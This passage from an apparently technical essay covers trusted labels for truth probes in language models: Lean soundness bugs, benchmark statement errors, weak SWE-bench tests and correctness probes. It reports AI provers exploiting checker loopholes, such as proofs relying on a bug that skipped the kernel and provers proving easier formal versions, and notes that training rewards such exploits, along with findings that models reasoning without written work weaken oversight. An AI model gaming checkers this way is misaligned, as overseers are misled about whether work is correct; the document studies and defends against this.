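If there is no quick check, a researcher can run the whole computation. This can be practical because testing a feature requires only a sample of questions. Suppose a small board game has a million positions of interest, and a program needs an hour to determine who wins from each by searching every line of play. Solving them all would take one processor 114 years, but solving 500 chosen at random would take three weeks.

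The researcher should choose the sample before knowing which positions are easy, then solve every position in it. Dropping the ones that take too long would bring back the bias towards easy questions. Recording each candidate feature's scores before the computation starts also helps, because nobody can then adjust a candidate to fit the answers.

In *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, Mian and Siddique (2026) use a large computation to verify that no three consecutive numbers below 10^14 are all powerful. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3².

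Mian and Siddique narrowed the search because checking every number below 10¹⁴ separately would be far too slow. Every second even number is divisible by 2 only once and so can't be powerful. Three consecutive powerful numbers would therefore have to start and end with odd numbers. Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³, so they could list these numbers directly. Below 10¹⁴, only seven pairs of odd powerful numbers differ by 2. The first is 25 and 27, and the number between them is 26 = 2 × 13, which is not powerful. The numbers between the other six pairs aren't powerful either.

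Checking everything up to 10⁹ at once in Lean's kernel needed more memory than was practical. Mian and Siddique therefore split the range into intervals and produced 3,524 certificates, 320 for a first run up to 10¹² and 3,204 for the run up to 10¹⁴. The kernel checked them in about 46 hours of processor time. A separate Python program calculated the expected result for every interval, and all of them matched the certificates.

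The statement "No three consecutive powerful numbers exist below 10¹⁴" now has a trusted label, but the conjecture that none exist at any size is still open. An earlier search went up to 10²², but its program is undocumented, so others would have to take the result on trust.

Forty-six hours is a long time to compute one label. Each of the 3,204 intervals could provide another question, such as whether it contains two odd powerful numbers that differ by 2, but at most six of the answers would be "yes" because the first interval contains two of the seven pairs. Long computations are more useful for questions for which both answers are common.

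### Questions with a precise computational meaning

Random checks, interactive proofs and long computations all need a question that specifies exactly what to compute, such as "Does A × B equal C?" The question "Does caffeine improve learning in college students?" doesn't do this. A black box could supply the judgements needed to answer it, but then IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem would no longer hold in general.

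Debate avoids this problem, but it assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single prover is enough in some cases, such as when the result would stay the same if a small share of the human answers changed. If 700 of 1,000 people answer "yes", for example, many answers could be wrong without changing the majority, so the verifier can check a random sample. But the verifier would have to check every answer if a single mistake could change the result, as it would if the result were whether the number of "yes" answers is even.

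In all these methods, a proof that uses human judgement is no more reliable than that judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the caffeine question to illustrate debate. One prover follows a plan to collect studies, exclude those with clear flaws and analyse the rest. When it excludes a study, it might estimate a 75% chance that a person would call the study flawed. If the other prover objects, human raters judge the study, and the first prover wins if close to 75% of them call it flawed. The final label is therefore what people would conclude if they carefully followed the plan. A human simulator could predict that label perfectly, even if the raters were wrong about the studies.

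## Guarding against false labels

A label can come from a computer check and still be wrong. The table lists four ways this happens.

| What goes wrong | How it produces a false label |
|---|---|
| The checker has a bug | It accepts a certificate that proves nothing |
| The setup around the checker is lax | The certificate relies on something nobody has proved, or never reaches the checker |
| The formal question is not the one people meant | The certificate is valid but answers a different question |
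| The tests are too weak | A faulty program passes them |

Random false labels shrink the difference in score between the truth feature and the other candidates, so the researcher needs more labels to detect it. False labels that follow a pattern are worse, because they can favour the wrong candidate. Suppose a fifth of the programs labelled "correct" are faulty but look right. On those programs, a feature that tracks whether code looks right will match the labels, and the truth feature will be marked wrong.

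### Bugs in the proof checker

Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. A bug that lets someone prove it is called a soundness bug. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same bug also lets them prove any other statement and its negation.

Lean's developers fixed five of these bugs in July and August 2026, and AI models helped to find all five. The release notes from Lean (2026) mention two other programs that can catch such bugs. The developers recommend Comparator for rechecking proofs from untrusted sources. Nanoda is an independent program that does the same job as Lean's own kernel.

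| Fixed | What was wrong | What other checks would have done |
|---|---|---|
| July 22, version 4.32.1 | The kernel allowed some definitions to contain variables that nothing had introduced | Comparator was not affected |
| July 28, version 4.32.2 | The kernel skipped part of its type check for some nested data types | Comparator was affected, but nanoda did not have the bug |
| August 21, version 4.33.1 | Whether the kernel treated two expressions as equal could depend on what it had compared earlier | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
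| August 21, version 4.33.1 | The kernel sometimes failed to notice that an expression was neither a statement nor data | Nanoda accepted the false proof, and lean4lean probably would not have |
| August 21, version 4.33.1 | A counter overflowed and corrupted the memory of the running kernel | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were not affected |

The three August fixes also appear in the notes for Lean version 4.34.0, released in September. According to those notes, triggering any of the three bugs takes deliberately constructed input. The bugs are no threat to mathematicians who check only their own work, but they matter to a researcher who gets proofs from an AI system.

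The bug fixed on July 28 had already produced a false result. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" made with AI help. Lean and nanoda both accepted it, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. Anyone labelling statements by searching for a proof or a refutation would have labelled the conjecture "false". Lean's developers say they fixed their kernel an hour after receiving a short version of the proof, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

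Nanoda did not share Lean's bug, but it accepted the disproof because, according to Lean, Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Two kernels can therefore agree on a false result when a proof exploits a different bug in each. They can also agree because they share a bug. For example, part of lean4lean is a port of the official kernel, and skybrian notes that it had the same nested-types bug.

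Running several kernels is still worthwhile, because a false proof then has to get past all of them. Lean's developers host a website where anyone can submit a kernel and see its results on a set of test files. *Test "orphan-rec"* is one that every kernel should reject. The official kernel, lean4lean and the current version of nanoda reject it, but at least three others accept it, as did an earlier version of nanoda.

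Lean is not unusual in having soundness bugs. Machine Logic points out that people have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### Gaps around the proof checker

A kernel confirms that a conclusion follows from the file's assumptions, so if a file contains the theorem itself as an axiom, a one-line proof that cites the axiom will pass. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five sets of Lean problems and flagged 199 unsafe axioms, all in ProverBench, which has only 325 problems.

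Writing "sorry" in place of a proof has a similar effect, because Lean lets later proofs cite the unproved statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend stating open problems with the keyword "proof_wanted", which prevents other proofs from citing the statement.

Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. Proofs in ordinary mathematics need at most three. One treats equivalent statements as equal, another makes related objects equal once they are grouped together, and the third picks an element from any nonempty collection. Any other axiom on the list is a reason to reject the proof or investigate further.

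The tactic native_decide adds such an axiom, which states that the results of compiled code can be trusted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this tactic to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The proof exploits a Lean function for splitting text, whose compiled version did not always match its logical definition. The error was not in the kernel, and the added axiom is visible in the proof's list of axioms. Lean 4.34.0 fixes the function.

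AXLE, a free online service, automates many of these checks. The user supplies a proof and a separate copy of the statement it should prove (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, *AXLE*, 2026). AXLE rejects the proof if it proves a different statement, contains "sorry", uses any axiom besides the standard three or is marked as unsafe code. The separate copy matters because a prover that can edit the statement may replace it with an easier one.

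AXLE assumes that the kernel has checked everything already loaded into Lean. A proof file can contain code that breaks this assumption by adding an unchecked "theorem". Comparator protects against that by rechecking every declaration in an isolated environment, which makes it slower. In a test by Xin and colleagues on 1,000 requests, AXLE typically took less than a second and comparator took 99 times as long.

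### Formal statements that mean something else

A perfect kernel would still give false labels if the formal statement didn't match the question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in 13 versions of their five problem sets, with 10,318 problems in total. Their automated checks produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, such as a division where nothing in the statement rules out dividing by zero. For 398 findings, the researchers have a machine-checked certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample to a supposed theorem.

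These figures are not an error rate, because one problem can produce several findings and many problems appear in several versions. Also, half of the 398 are the axioms in ProverBench, which don't show that a statement is wrong. FormalMath, the largest set, had 141 certified faults in 5,560 problems, or about one for every 39.

One FormalMath problem compares two sets of whole numbers, M and N. M contains the numbers of the form a² + 1, and N contains those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive. The claim that N contains everything in M and something else is true. Setting b = a + 2 turns b² − 4b + 5 into a² + 1, so everything in M is in N. Setting b = 2 gives 1, which is in N but not in M.

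The Lean version uses natural numbers, which can't be negative. Lean therefore gives 0 whenever a subtraction would go below zero, which changes N:

| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in the Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In Lean, N no longer contains 2, but M still does, so the claim is false and its negation has a valid proof. The reverse claim, that M contains everything in N and something else, is false in ordinary arithmetic but true in Lean. If a researcher gave the model the English wording but used Lean's labels, a feature that tracked the truth would be marked wrong on both claims.

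Contradictory assumptions can also make labels unreliable, because they make every conclusion provable. Another FormalMath problem describes a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n always divides aₙ. The Lean version mistakenly includes n = 0. Lean's list of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. No sequence can satisfy this, so Lean will accept a proof of anything about such a sequence.

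The original claim is true, so its label happens to be right. But suppose a researcher wants a false statement to pair with it and changes the conclusion to "n² always divides aₙ". This is false because 4 does not divide a₂ = 2, but Lean would still label it "true" because the assumptions contradict each other. A quick test for this problem is to run a prover to try to derive False from the assumptions alone.

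AI systems that write long formal proofs can introduce similar errors, which Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) call statement drift in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. They used AI agents to write 126,367 lines of Lean for a theorem about interactive proofs with quantum provers. One step in the published argument shows that two expressions are equal. An early Lean draft defined the first expression as the second, so the equality held automatically and the draft omitted the required argument.

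Counting the gaps marked "sorry" did not reveal such problems. At one point the project had only one such gap left, but 114 of its 283 target statements were still incomplete. After the proof was finished, one of the original paper's authors compared the project's main statements with the published ones and helped review the definitions behind them.

Language models can help with this kind of review, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known faults or corrections. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

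### Faulty programs that pass their tests

Weak tests are probably the most common source of false labels for programs. In the SWE-bench benchmark, AI agents try to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Developers wrote those tests with one fix in mind, so a different fix can pass without solving the problem.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) describes a task that involves sending a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The tests used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

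The earlier *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for two parts of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified. The table compares its results with those of SWE-ABS and *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), in which models repair programs with planted bugs.

| Tests or benchmark | Patches examined | Share found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, Lite | 599 passing patches for 23 tasks with weak tests | 28.4% |
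| UTBoost, Verified | 584 passing patches for 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% |
| UTBoost, Verified, later patches | 11,041 passing patches across the benchmark | 0.95% |
| SWE-ABS, Verified | The same 11,041 patches | 19.8% |
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | Passing repairs of planted bugs | About 1.85% |

The 28.4% and 15.7% figures are high partly because they cover only tasks whose tests were already known to be weak, so they aren't the share of all passing patches that were wrong.

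The effort put into finding errors makes an even bigger difference, so a low error rate may only reflect a weak search. On the same 11,041 patches, the SWE-ABS tests rejected about 21 times as many as the UTBoost tests. SWE-ABS first has a language model write wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. It exposed at least one wrong patch for 251 of the 500 tasks, compared with 10 for UTBoost.

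New tests can also be too strict. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the SWE-ABS tests required details of the reference patch that a correct solution didn't need. The researchers corrected these tests by hand before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out those tasks gives 15.2%, so most of the result doesn't depend on the corrections.

The rate for planted bugs is low partly because most of these programs are short and the researchers kept a bug only if the existing tests caught it. The tests therefore cover the part of the program that needs fixing. In SWE-bench, a patch can go wrong in parts of a large project that the tests don't cover.

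Software that reads test results can make mistakes too. SWE-bench's original log reader misread the names of some tests, for example when a result was spread over two lines. UTBoost corrected the records for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and found 79 patches that the benchmark had wrongly counted as passing.

If 19.8% of passing programs are wrong, then 198 of every 1,000 "correct" labels are false. Labels that record a program's output avoid this problem.

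### Why certificates from an optimised model need stricter checks

A checker that works well on ordinary mistakes may fail against a model trained to get past it. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a million bad proofs. If a researcher checks one bad proof for each of 1,000 false statements, the chance of even one false label is about 0.1%. If a prover instead makes 10,000 independent attempts at each statement and keeps any that pass, the chance of a false label is about 1% per statement:

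1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

The researcher should then expect about ten false labels. Training can greatly increase that number because it rewards whatever the checker accepts. A model that finds a loophole by chance is therefore likely to use it again. If the loophole works for every statement, all 1,000 labels could be false.

Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean sometimes let a tactic called "apply?" report success even though the theorem had never reached the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Provers can also exploit errors in translating a problem into formal language. An AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was easier than the problem he intended.

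A bad proof of a true statement still gives the right label. The risk of a false label is greatest for false statements that are hard to refute, because the prover has more time to find a loophole before anyone finds a counterexample. Researchers would also most like to use these statements, since people are less likely to know the answers.

Planted factoring problems don't have this weakness, because nobody chooses the primes to fool the checker. For proofs, keeping one checker out of the prover's training helps, because the model then gets no reward for exploiting bugs found only in that checker. It may still learn to exploit bugs that the checkers share.

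### A checking routine

These checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Steps 2 and 4 are for proofs and step 6 is for programs.

1. **Record the setup.** Use Lean 4.34.0 or later, and save the version number and certificate with each label. If someone later finds a bug, the affected labels can then be checked again. Turn off Lean's "autoImplicit" option, which can hide a mistyped name by treating it as a new variable.
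2. **Check the statement and axioms.** Compare what the proof establishes with a separate copy of the statement. Reject proofs that use "sorry", native_decide or any axiom outside the standard three. AXLE usually does this in under a second.
3. **Look for contradictions.** Try to prove False from each statement's assumptions, and spend some time looking for a proof of the opposite answer even after one answer has passed. Also include some statements that are known to be false and see whether any of them get the label "true".
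4. **Use other checkers.** Run comparator, the latest version of nanoda and at least one other kernel. Set aside any proof on which they disagree.
5. **Have a model review the wording.** It should compare each English question with its formal version and flag possible differences for a person to check. The GPT-5.2 review cost about 7 cents per problem.
6. **Strengthen the tests.** Write faulty programs that pass the existing tests, then add tests that catch them. Make sure that several different correct programs still pass. SWE-ABS spent about $5 for each task on which it exposed a wrong patch.
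7. **Have experts read a random sample.** They should not know which labels each candidate feature matched, because they might otherwise correct only the labels that count against their favourite. If they read 300 labels and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a sample of that size would contain no mistakes only about 5% of the time.

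## Finding questions that a model can answer and people cannot

A set of labels can be free of errors and still fail to separate a truth feature from a human simulator. A deciding question has to meet three conditions:

1. The answer is present in the activations that the probe reads.
2. A person with a computer would get it right only by luck.
3. Somebody can obtain a trusted label for it.

Most of the questions that are easiest to make fail at least one of them:

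| Question | In the activations? | Beyond a person with a computer? | Label available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is larger? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What does a program output after 1,002 rounds of its loop? | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Does one law about magmas imply another? | Not tested | Rarely | Yes |
| How does the smaller prime factor of a new 270-digit number end? | No | Yes | Yes, if the researcher chose the primes |

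### Why the person gets a computer

The people who wrote the training data had calculators, search engines and programming languages. Someone who posts a program's output online has usually run the program. A feature that tracks what such people would report could therefore be right about all 1,002 rounds, even though hardly anyone would work through them by hand. The magma questions have the same weakness, because anyone can install the solver by Ma and colleagues and get answers that match the labels.

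The second and third conditions can both hold, even though the label comes from a computer too, because whoever makes the label can have something the person lacks, such as the secret primes, a year of processor time or a proof that an AI system found. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher should fix the person's resources in advance. A reasonable choice would be one hour, a laptop and the software that existed when the model's training data ended.

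This standard excludes most pure calculation. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each word it reads. A model with 100 billion weights therefore does about 10 trillion operations on a 50-word question, and a laptop can do that many in a few minutes. Any advantage the model has over a person with a laptop probably comes from something it learned in training that nobody knows how to program, such as a sense of which mathematical statements tend to be true.

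### Why publication uses up a question

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages in early October 2026. On October 14 the project published everything, including the human and AI solutions, so the problems were fresh for less than two weeks.

Later models may have memorized the published solutions, as with the factors of RSA-896. The truth feature would still be right, but so would the human simulator, because a person could look the answer up. These questions would then no longer distinguish the two.

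Each label should therefore include the date its answer became public, and researchers should use the label only on models whose training data ended before that date. Those models stay usable as long as someone keeps their weights. Researchers should be more careful with a model that helped find the answer, because its developer may have trained it on drafts.

### Answers from one pass and answers from a long search

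A probe on a bare statement reads the activations after the model has processed the text once. In a model with 80 layers, those activations come from at most 80 sequential rounds of computation, however hard the question is. Writing out its reasoning lets the model compute for longer, because each word it writes is fed back into the first layer, carrying intermediate results forward. After 10,000 words, it has gone through about 800,000 rounds.

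Scores on hard benchmarks rarely show whether a model can answer without long reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but such tests normally let a model reason at length before it answers. The systems in the First Proof test, for example, had 24 hours. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), most of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt, but a single prompt can still start a very long chain of reasoning.

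In a test closer to what a probe needs, the UK AI Security Institute asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. The test was part of the institute's research into how easily people can oversee new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening.

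This is bad news for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, but it means that more hard questions now meet the first condition. They still don't meet the second, because a student who needs 40 minutes does get the answer. These problems can therefore rule out a simulator of an ordinary person or a hurried expert, but not a simulator of an expert who has an hour.

Researchers outside the AI companies have even fewer models to choose from, because they can usually record activations only from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In the First Proof test, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems when the organisers ran it directly. The only system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, made major errors on every problem. For now, the companies that own the strongest models are in the best position to look for deciding questions.

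### Open problems that AI systems settled in 2026

Open problems are questions that people have not yet been able to answer, and some famous ones were solved in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis is a claim about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero.

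The label is about as trustworthy as a label can be. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the 17 million lines of Lean prove the standard statement of the hypothesis. They also ran the proof through several checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof, which is stronger protection than running several ordinary kernels.

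Three days later Anthropic posted a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. VP ≠ VNP concerns how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large grid is quick to compute, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent is not. OpenAI posted its own proof about four hours after Anthropic. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). They therefore give partly independent support for the label.

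Neither result would help much in choosing between candidate features. Most experts already expected both statements to be true, and a human simulator would have labeled them true in October. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis is a better case, because researchers had widely relied on that hypothesis and a simulator would probably have labeled it true, but it is only one question. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also took months of guided work with Claude, as Torres reports, so there is little reason to think that a single pass over the bare statement would reflect more than expert opinion.

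Less famous problems may be more useful, and there are many more of them. Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, counts 722 papers in OpenAI's release of AI-written solutions. The best candidates are published conjectures that turned out to be false, because they put a wrong human answer on record. These conjectures would all be labeled "false", so the set would also need true statements that people doubted.

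### Lemmas inside the long proofs

Long formal proofs contain far more material than their final theorems. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis has 175,187 files, averaging about 97 lines each. If the average file contains at least one lemma, the proof supplies more than 175,000 statements labeled "true".

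People have probably formed opinions about few of these lemmas. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and someone who read ten pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need over twelve years to finish. But a lemma that nobody has read may still be easy for people to prove. Formal proofs contain many routine steps, such as showing that two ways of writing the same sum are equal, and standard software can prove many of them.

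Many other lemmas are hard to turn into a question. Those in the Riemann proof draw on much of modern number theory, and a statement that depends on forty special definitions won't fit in a short prompt. The VP ≠ VNP proofs probably contain more lemmas that a prompt can explain, because they deal largely with polynomials and simple operations on them. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, and *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines.

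The researcher can make matching false statements the same way as for ordinary theorems, but should also remove each lemma's name, because Lean users often name lemmas after their conclusions.

### A task at which models beat people in one pass

The clearest published example of the first two conditions uses blog posts rather than proofs. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues used pairs of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. Five people labelled 100 test pairs and got 60% right. On another 48 pairs, which the researchers used as examples in prompts, human labels were right only 53.8% of the time. A model that learned from correct labels reached 80%.

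It also reached 80% with no outside labels. The researchers' method searches for a set of answers that the model can easily predict from one another and that follow a simple rule, here that A and B cannot both be the man's post. The model answers directly, without written reasoning, so a probe at the same position has a good chance of finding the answer.

The task is weaker on the other two points. The labels are the bloggers' own reports about themselves, which no program can confirm. The human score comes from people reading the posts unaided, and someone who trained a simple word-counting program on other blogs would probably do better than 60%. The collection also dates from 2006, so a model may have memorized details about some of the bloggers.

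The same researchers built a task on which their method had to fail. They told the model to judge which of two poems was better, but counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. A language model can easily detect the word "sun", but nothing in the instructions connected the word with quality. For a truth feature, too, the model must have the relevant information, and the question must be worded so that this information bears on whether the statement is true.

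### Showing the model answers that people could not have given

Burns suggested a direct way to find out whether a model can answer questions that people cannot. The researcher puts several hard questions in the prompt with their verified answers, adds a new question of the same kind and checks whether the model answers it correctly. Burns predicted that a model with the knowledge would do so, perhaps after small changes to its training. A model that predicts text should follow a run of correct answers with another correct one, whereas it should follow a hard question on its own with the poor answer a person would give. The gender task comes close to this test, since correct examples brought out more of the model's ability than examples labelled by people did.

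The number of examples the test needs depends on how well the model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose the model in effect weighs whether the person who wrote the answers in the prompt knows the subject or is guessing. If the model can identify every correct answer with certainty, each correct example doubles the odds that the writer knows the subject, because a guesser would be right only half the time. Ten correct examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

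Now suppose the model leans the right way on 70% of the questions, with 70% confidence each time. An example that agrees with its leaning multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and one that disagrees multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Ten typical examples then give

1.4⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 2.3

and it takes about 84 to reach 1,000. A prompt with ten examples could therefore fail to bring out knowledge that would be very useful for choosing a probe.

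The researcher should read the model's answer immediately after the question, with tools and written reasoning turned off, then repeat the test with the labels on the prompt's examples shuffled. If shuffling makes no difference, the model isn't learning from the labels. If the model passes only when the prompt includes examples, the probe should read activations from the same kind of prompt, because activations from the statement alone may not contain the answer.

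Passing a test on these questions shows that the model can produce the answers, but not that a linear probe can read them. Burns estimated a 75–80% chance that future models would represent the truth of such statements in a form like the one CCS finds in current models. Much of that probability came from cases in which someone first adjusts the prompt or the training.

### Filtering a large set

The counts below are invented, but they show how quickly a large collection can shrink. The cheap steps come first.

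| Step | Statements left |
|---|---|
| Collect lemmas that became public after the model's training data ended | 20,000 |
| Keep those that a short prompt can state with their definitions | 6,000 |
| Alter each lemma, and keep it with its altered version if a checker accepts a refutation of the latter | 4,000 (2,000 pairs) |
| Drop a pair if existing software on a laptop settles either statement within an hour | 2,000 (1,000 pairs) |
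| Sort the pairs into ten equal topics and set half of each topic aside for measurement | 1,000 |
| Keep topics in which the model gets at least 65 of the 100 measurement statements right | 300 |
| Keep topics in which mathematicians with a laptop and an hour score close to 50% | 200 |

The model is tested before the mathematicians because testing it takes far less time. The mathematicians would need 120 hours to try 40 statements in each of the three remaining topics. The threshold is 65 correct answers out of 100 because some topics would pass a lower one by luck. A model that guesses gets at least 60 right about 3% of the time, but at least 65 only about 0.2% of the time.

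The last two steps keep or drop whole topics, using statements that play no part in the final choice. Keeping individual statements that the model got right and people got wrong, though simpler, would create a false difference between them. A model that guesses on 1,000 statements gets about 500 right, and its accuracy on those 500 alone is 100%. Any feature that tracks the model's guesses would also score highly on them. Similarly, keeping only statements that people got wrong would push a human simulator's score below chance.

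Forty statements per topic give only a rough measure of people's accuracy. People whose true accuracy is 60% would average 24 out of 40, which is hard to distinguish from the 20 expected from guessing. Publishing their score is better than calling the topic impossible for people.

The table could also end with no questions left, especially for an open-weight model. The researcher can give people less time or take away the laptop, and some questions will then qualify. But choosing a feature with those questions rules out only a simulator of a person working under the same limits.

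## Probes that read whether a model's own answer is right

A question can help choose a truth feature only if the model's activations contain the answer. One way to test this is to have the model answer questions, check its answers by computer, and see whether a probe can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Several groups have built such probes since 2025, often to save computing time or catch faulty code. Many of them score highly, but they may largely be detecting the question's difficulty or the model's confidence.

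### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

A correctness probe scores an answer that the model has written or is about to write, whereas a truth probe scores a statement that the model reads. The statement "The smaller prime factor of 8051 ends in 3" is true whichever model reads it. If we instead ask for the last digit of that factor, one model may answer 3 and another 7, and the same model may answer differently on a second attempt. The label "correct" therefore depends on the model and the attempt as well as on arithmetic.

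Models fail more often on hard questions, so a correctness probe can predict many errors by detecting question difficulty, without any information about the answer. Matched true and false statements prevent this because both concern the same question.

Verifiable tasks make correctness easy to study because a researcher can sample thousands of answers and label them with a checker. The wrong answers are mistakes that models really make, so nobody has to invent false ones.

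### Answers reached in the middle of reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied six open-weight models that reason at length before answering. They split the reasoning at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", where a model often starts a new attempt. Another language model extracted the answer reached in each part and compared it with the known correct answer. A small probe read the activations at the end of each part and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

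When the training and test problems came from the same dataset, every probe had an AUROC above 0.7, and one exceeded 0.9 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The probes were well calibrated, meaning that of the answers they rated 80% likely to be right, about 80% were. The average error in these estimates was at most 0.10 in 21 of 24 tests. A probe trained on mathematics scored much lower when judging answers to logic puzzles.

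The researchers used one probe to stop an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning at the first answer the probe rated more than 85% likely to be right. On a set of competition problems, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) and got 88.2% right instead of 88.6%. With a threshold of 90%, it wrote 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was less accurate for the same number of tokens. But a probe that only recognised easy problems could also reduce the number of tokens, by stopping sooner on those problems.

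Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict correctness before the model finished writing the answer. Their probes were about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a part and 79% accurate at the end. About 77% of the model's intermediate answers on these problems were right, so always predicting "right" would have done nearly as well as the best probe. The AUROC of 0.84 at the end is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how common right answers are.

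### Code that a model writes

A probe can predict success before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model solved 40.1% of 444 programming tasks on its first attempt. A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted which tasks it would solve with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after the researcher removed the effect of length. But length is only one sign of difficulty, and with one attempt per task, the experiment can't show whether the probe predicts the success of that particular attempt or only detects that the task is easy for the model.

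*Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProbe, a system that learns which layers and positions to read. The researchers sampled ten programs per task from each of six code models and labelled a program "correct" if it passed the task's tests. The table gives average accuracy over the six models. The first row is calculated from the numbers of correct and incorrect programs.

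| Method | HumanEval, short tasks | DevEval, tasks from real projects |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common label | 64% | 82% |
| AutoProbe | 67% | 82% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini reading the code | 94% | 76% |

AutoProbe is therefore only slightly better than always giving the same answer on HumanEval, and no better on DevEval. It may still rank programs better than these figures suggest, but Vu and colleagues did not measure AUROC.

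AutoProbe was also trained on seven programming languages and tested on an eighth. Its average F1, a score that balances missed errors against false alarms, was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for a classifier that read only the code. However, the tasks were the same in every language, so AutoProbe could have learned which tasks the model often gets wrong. It transferred less well between models. On Code Llama, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.52 when the training data came from two other models.

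*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studied agents that edit real software projects over dozens of steps. The researchers recorded 22,714 runs by two open-weight models on 1,231 tasks and ran each project's tests after every edit. A linear probe predicted whether the current code passed with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for the better model. No task appeared in both the training and test data, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50.

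Silva and colleagues also predicted whether the code would pass later in the run. For one model, the AUROC fell from 0.77 for the current code to about 0.55 for the code 25 steps later on one benchmark, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the other. They conclude that the model represents programs it has yet to write, but there are simpler explanations. A probe that recognises easy tasks would score above 0.5 however far ahead it predicted, and the median run has only two edits, so the code is often unchanged 25 steps later. The agents also run tests themselves, so the result may already be in the text when the probe reads it.

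### How one model checks its answers

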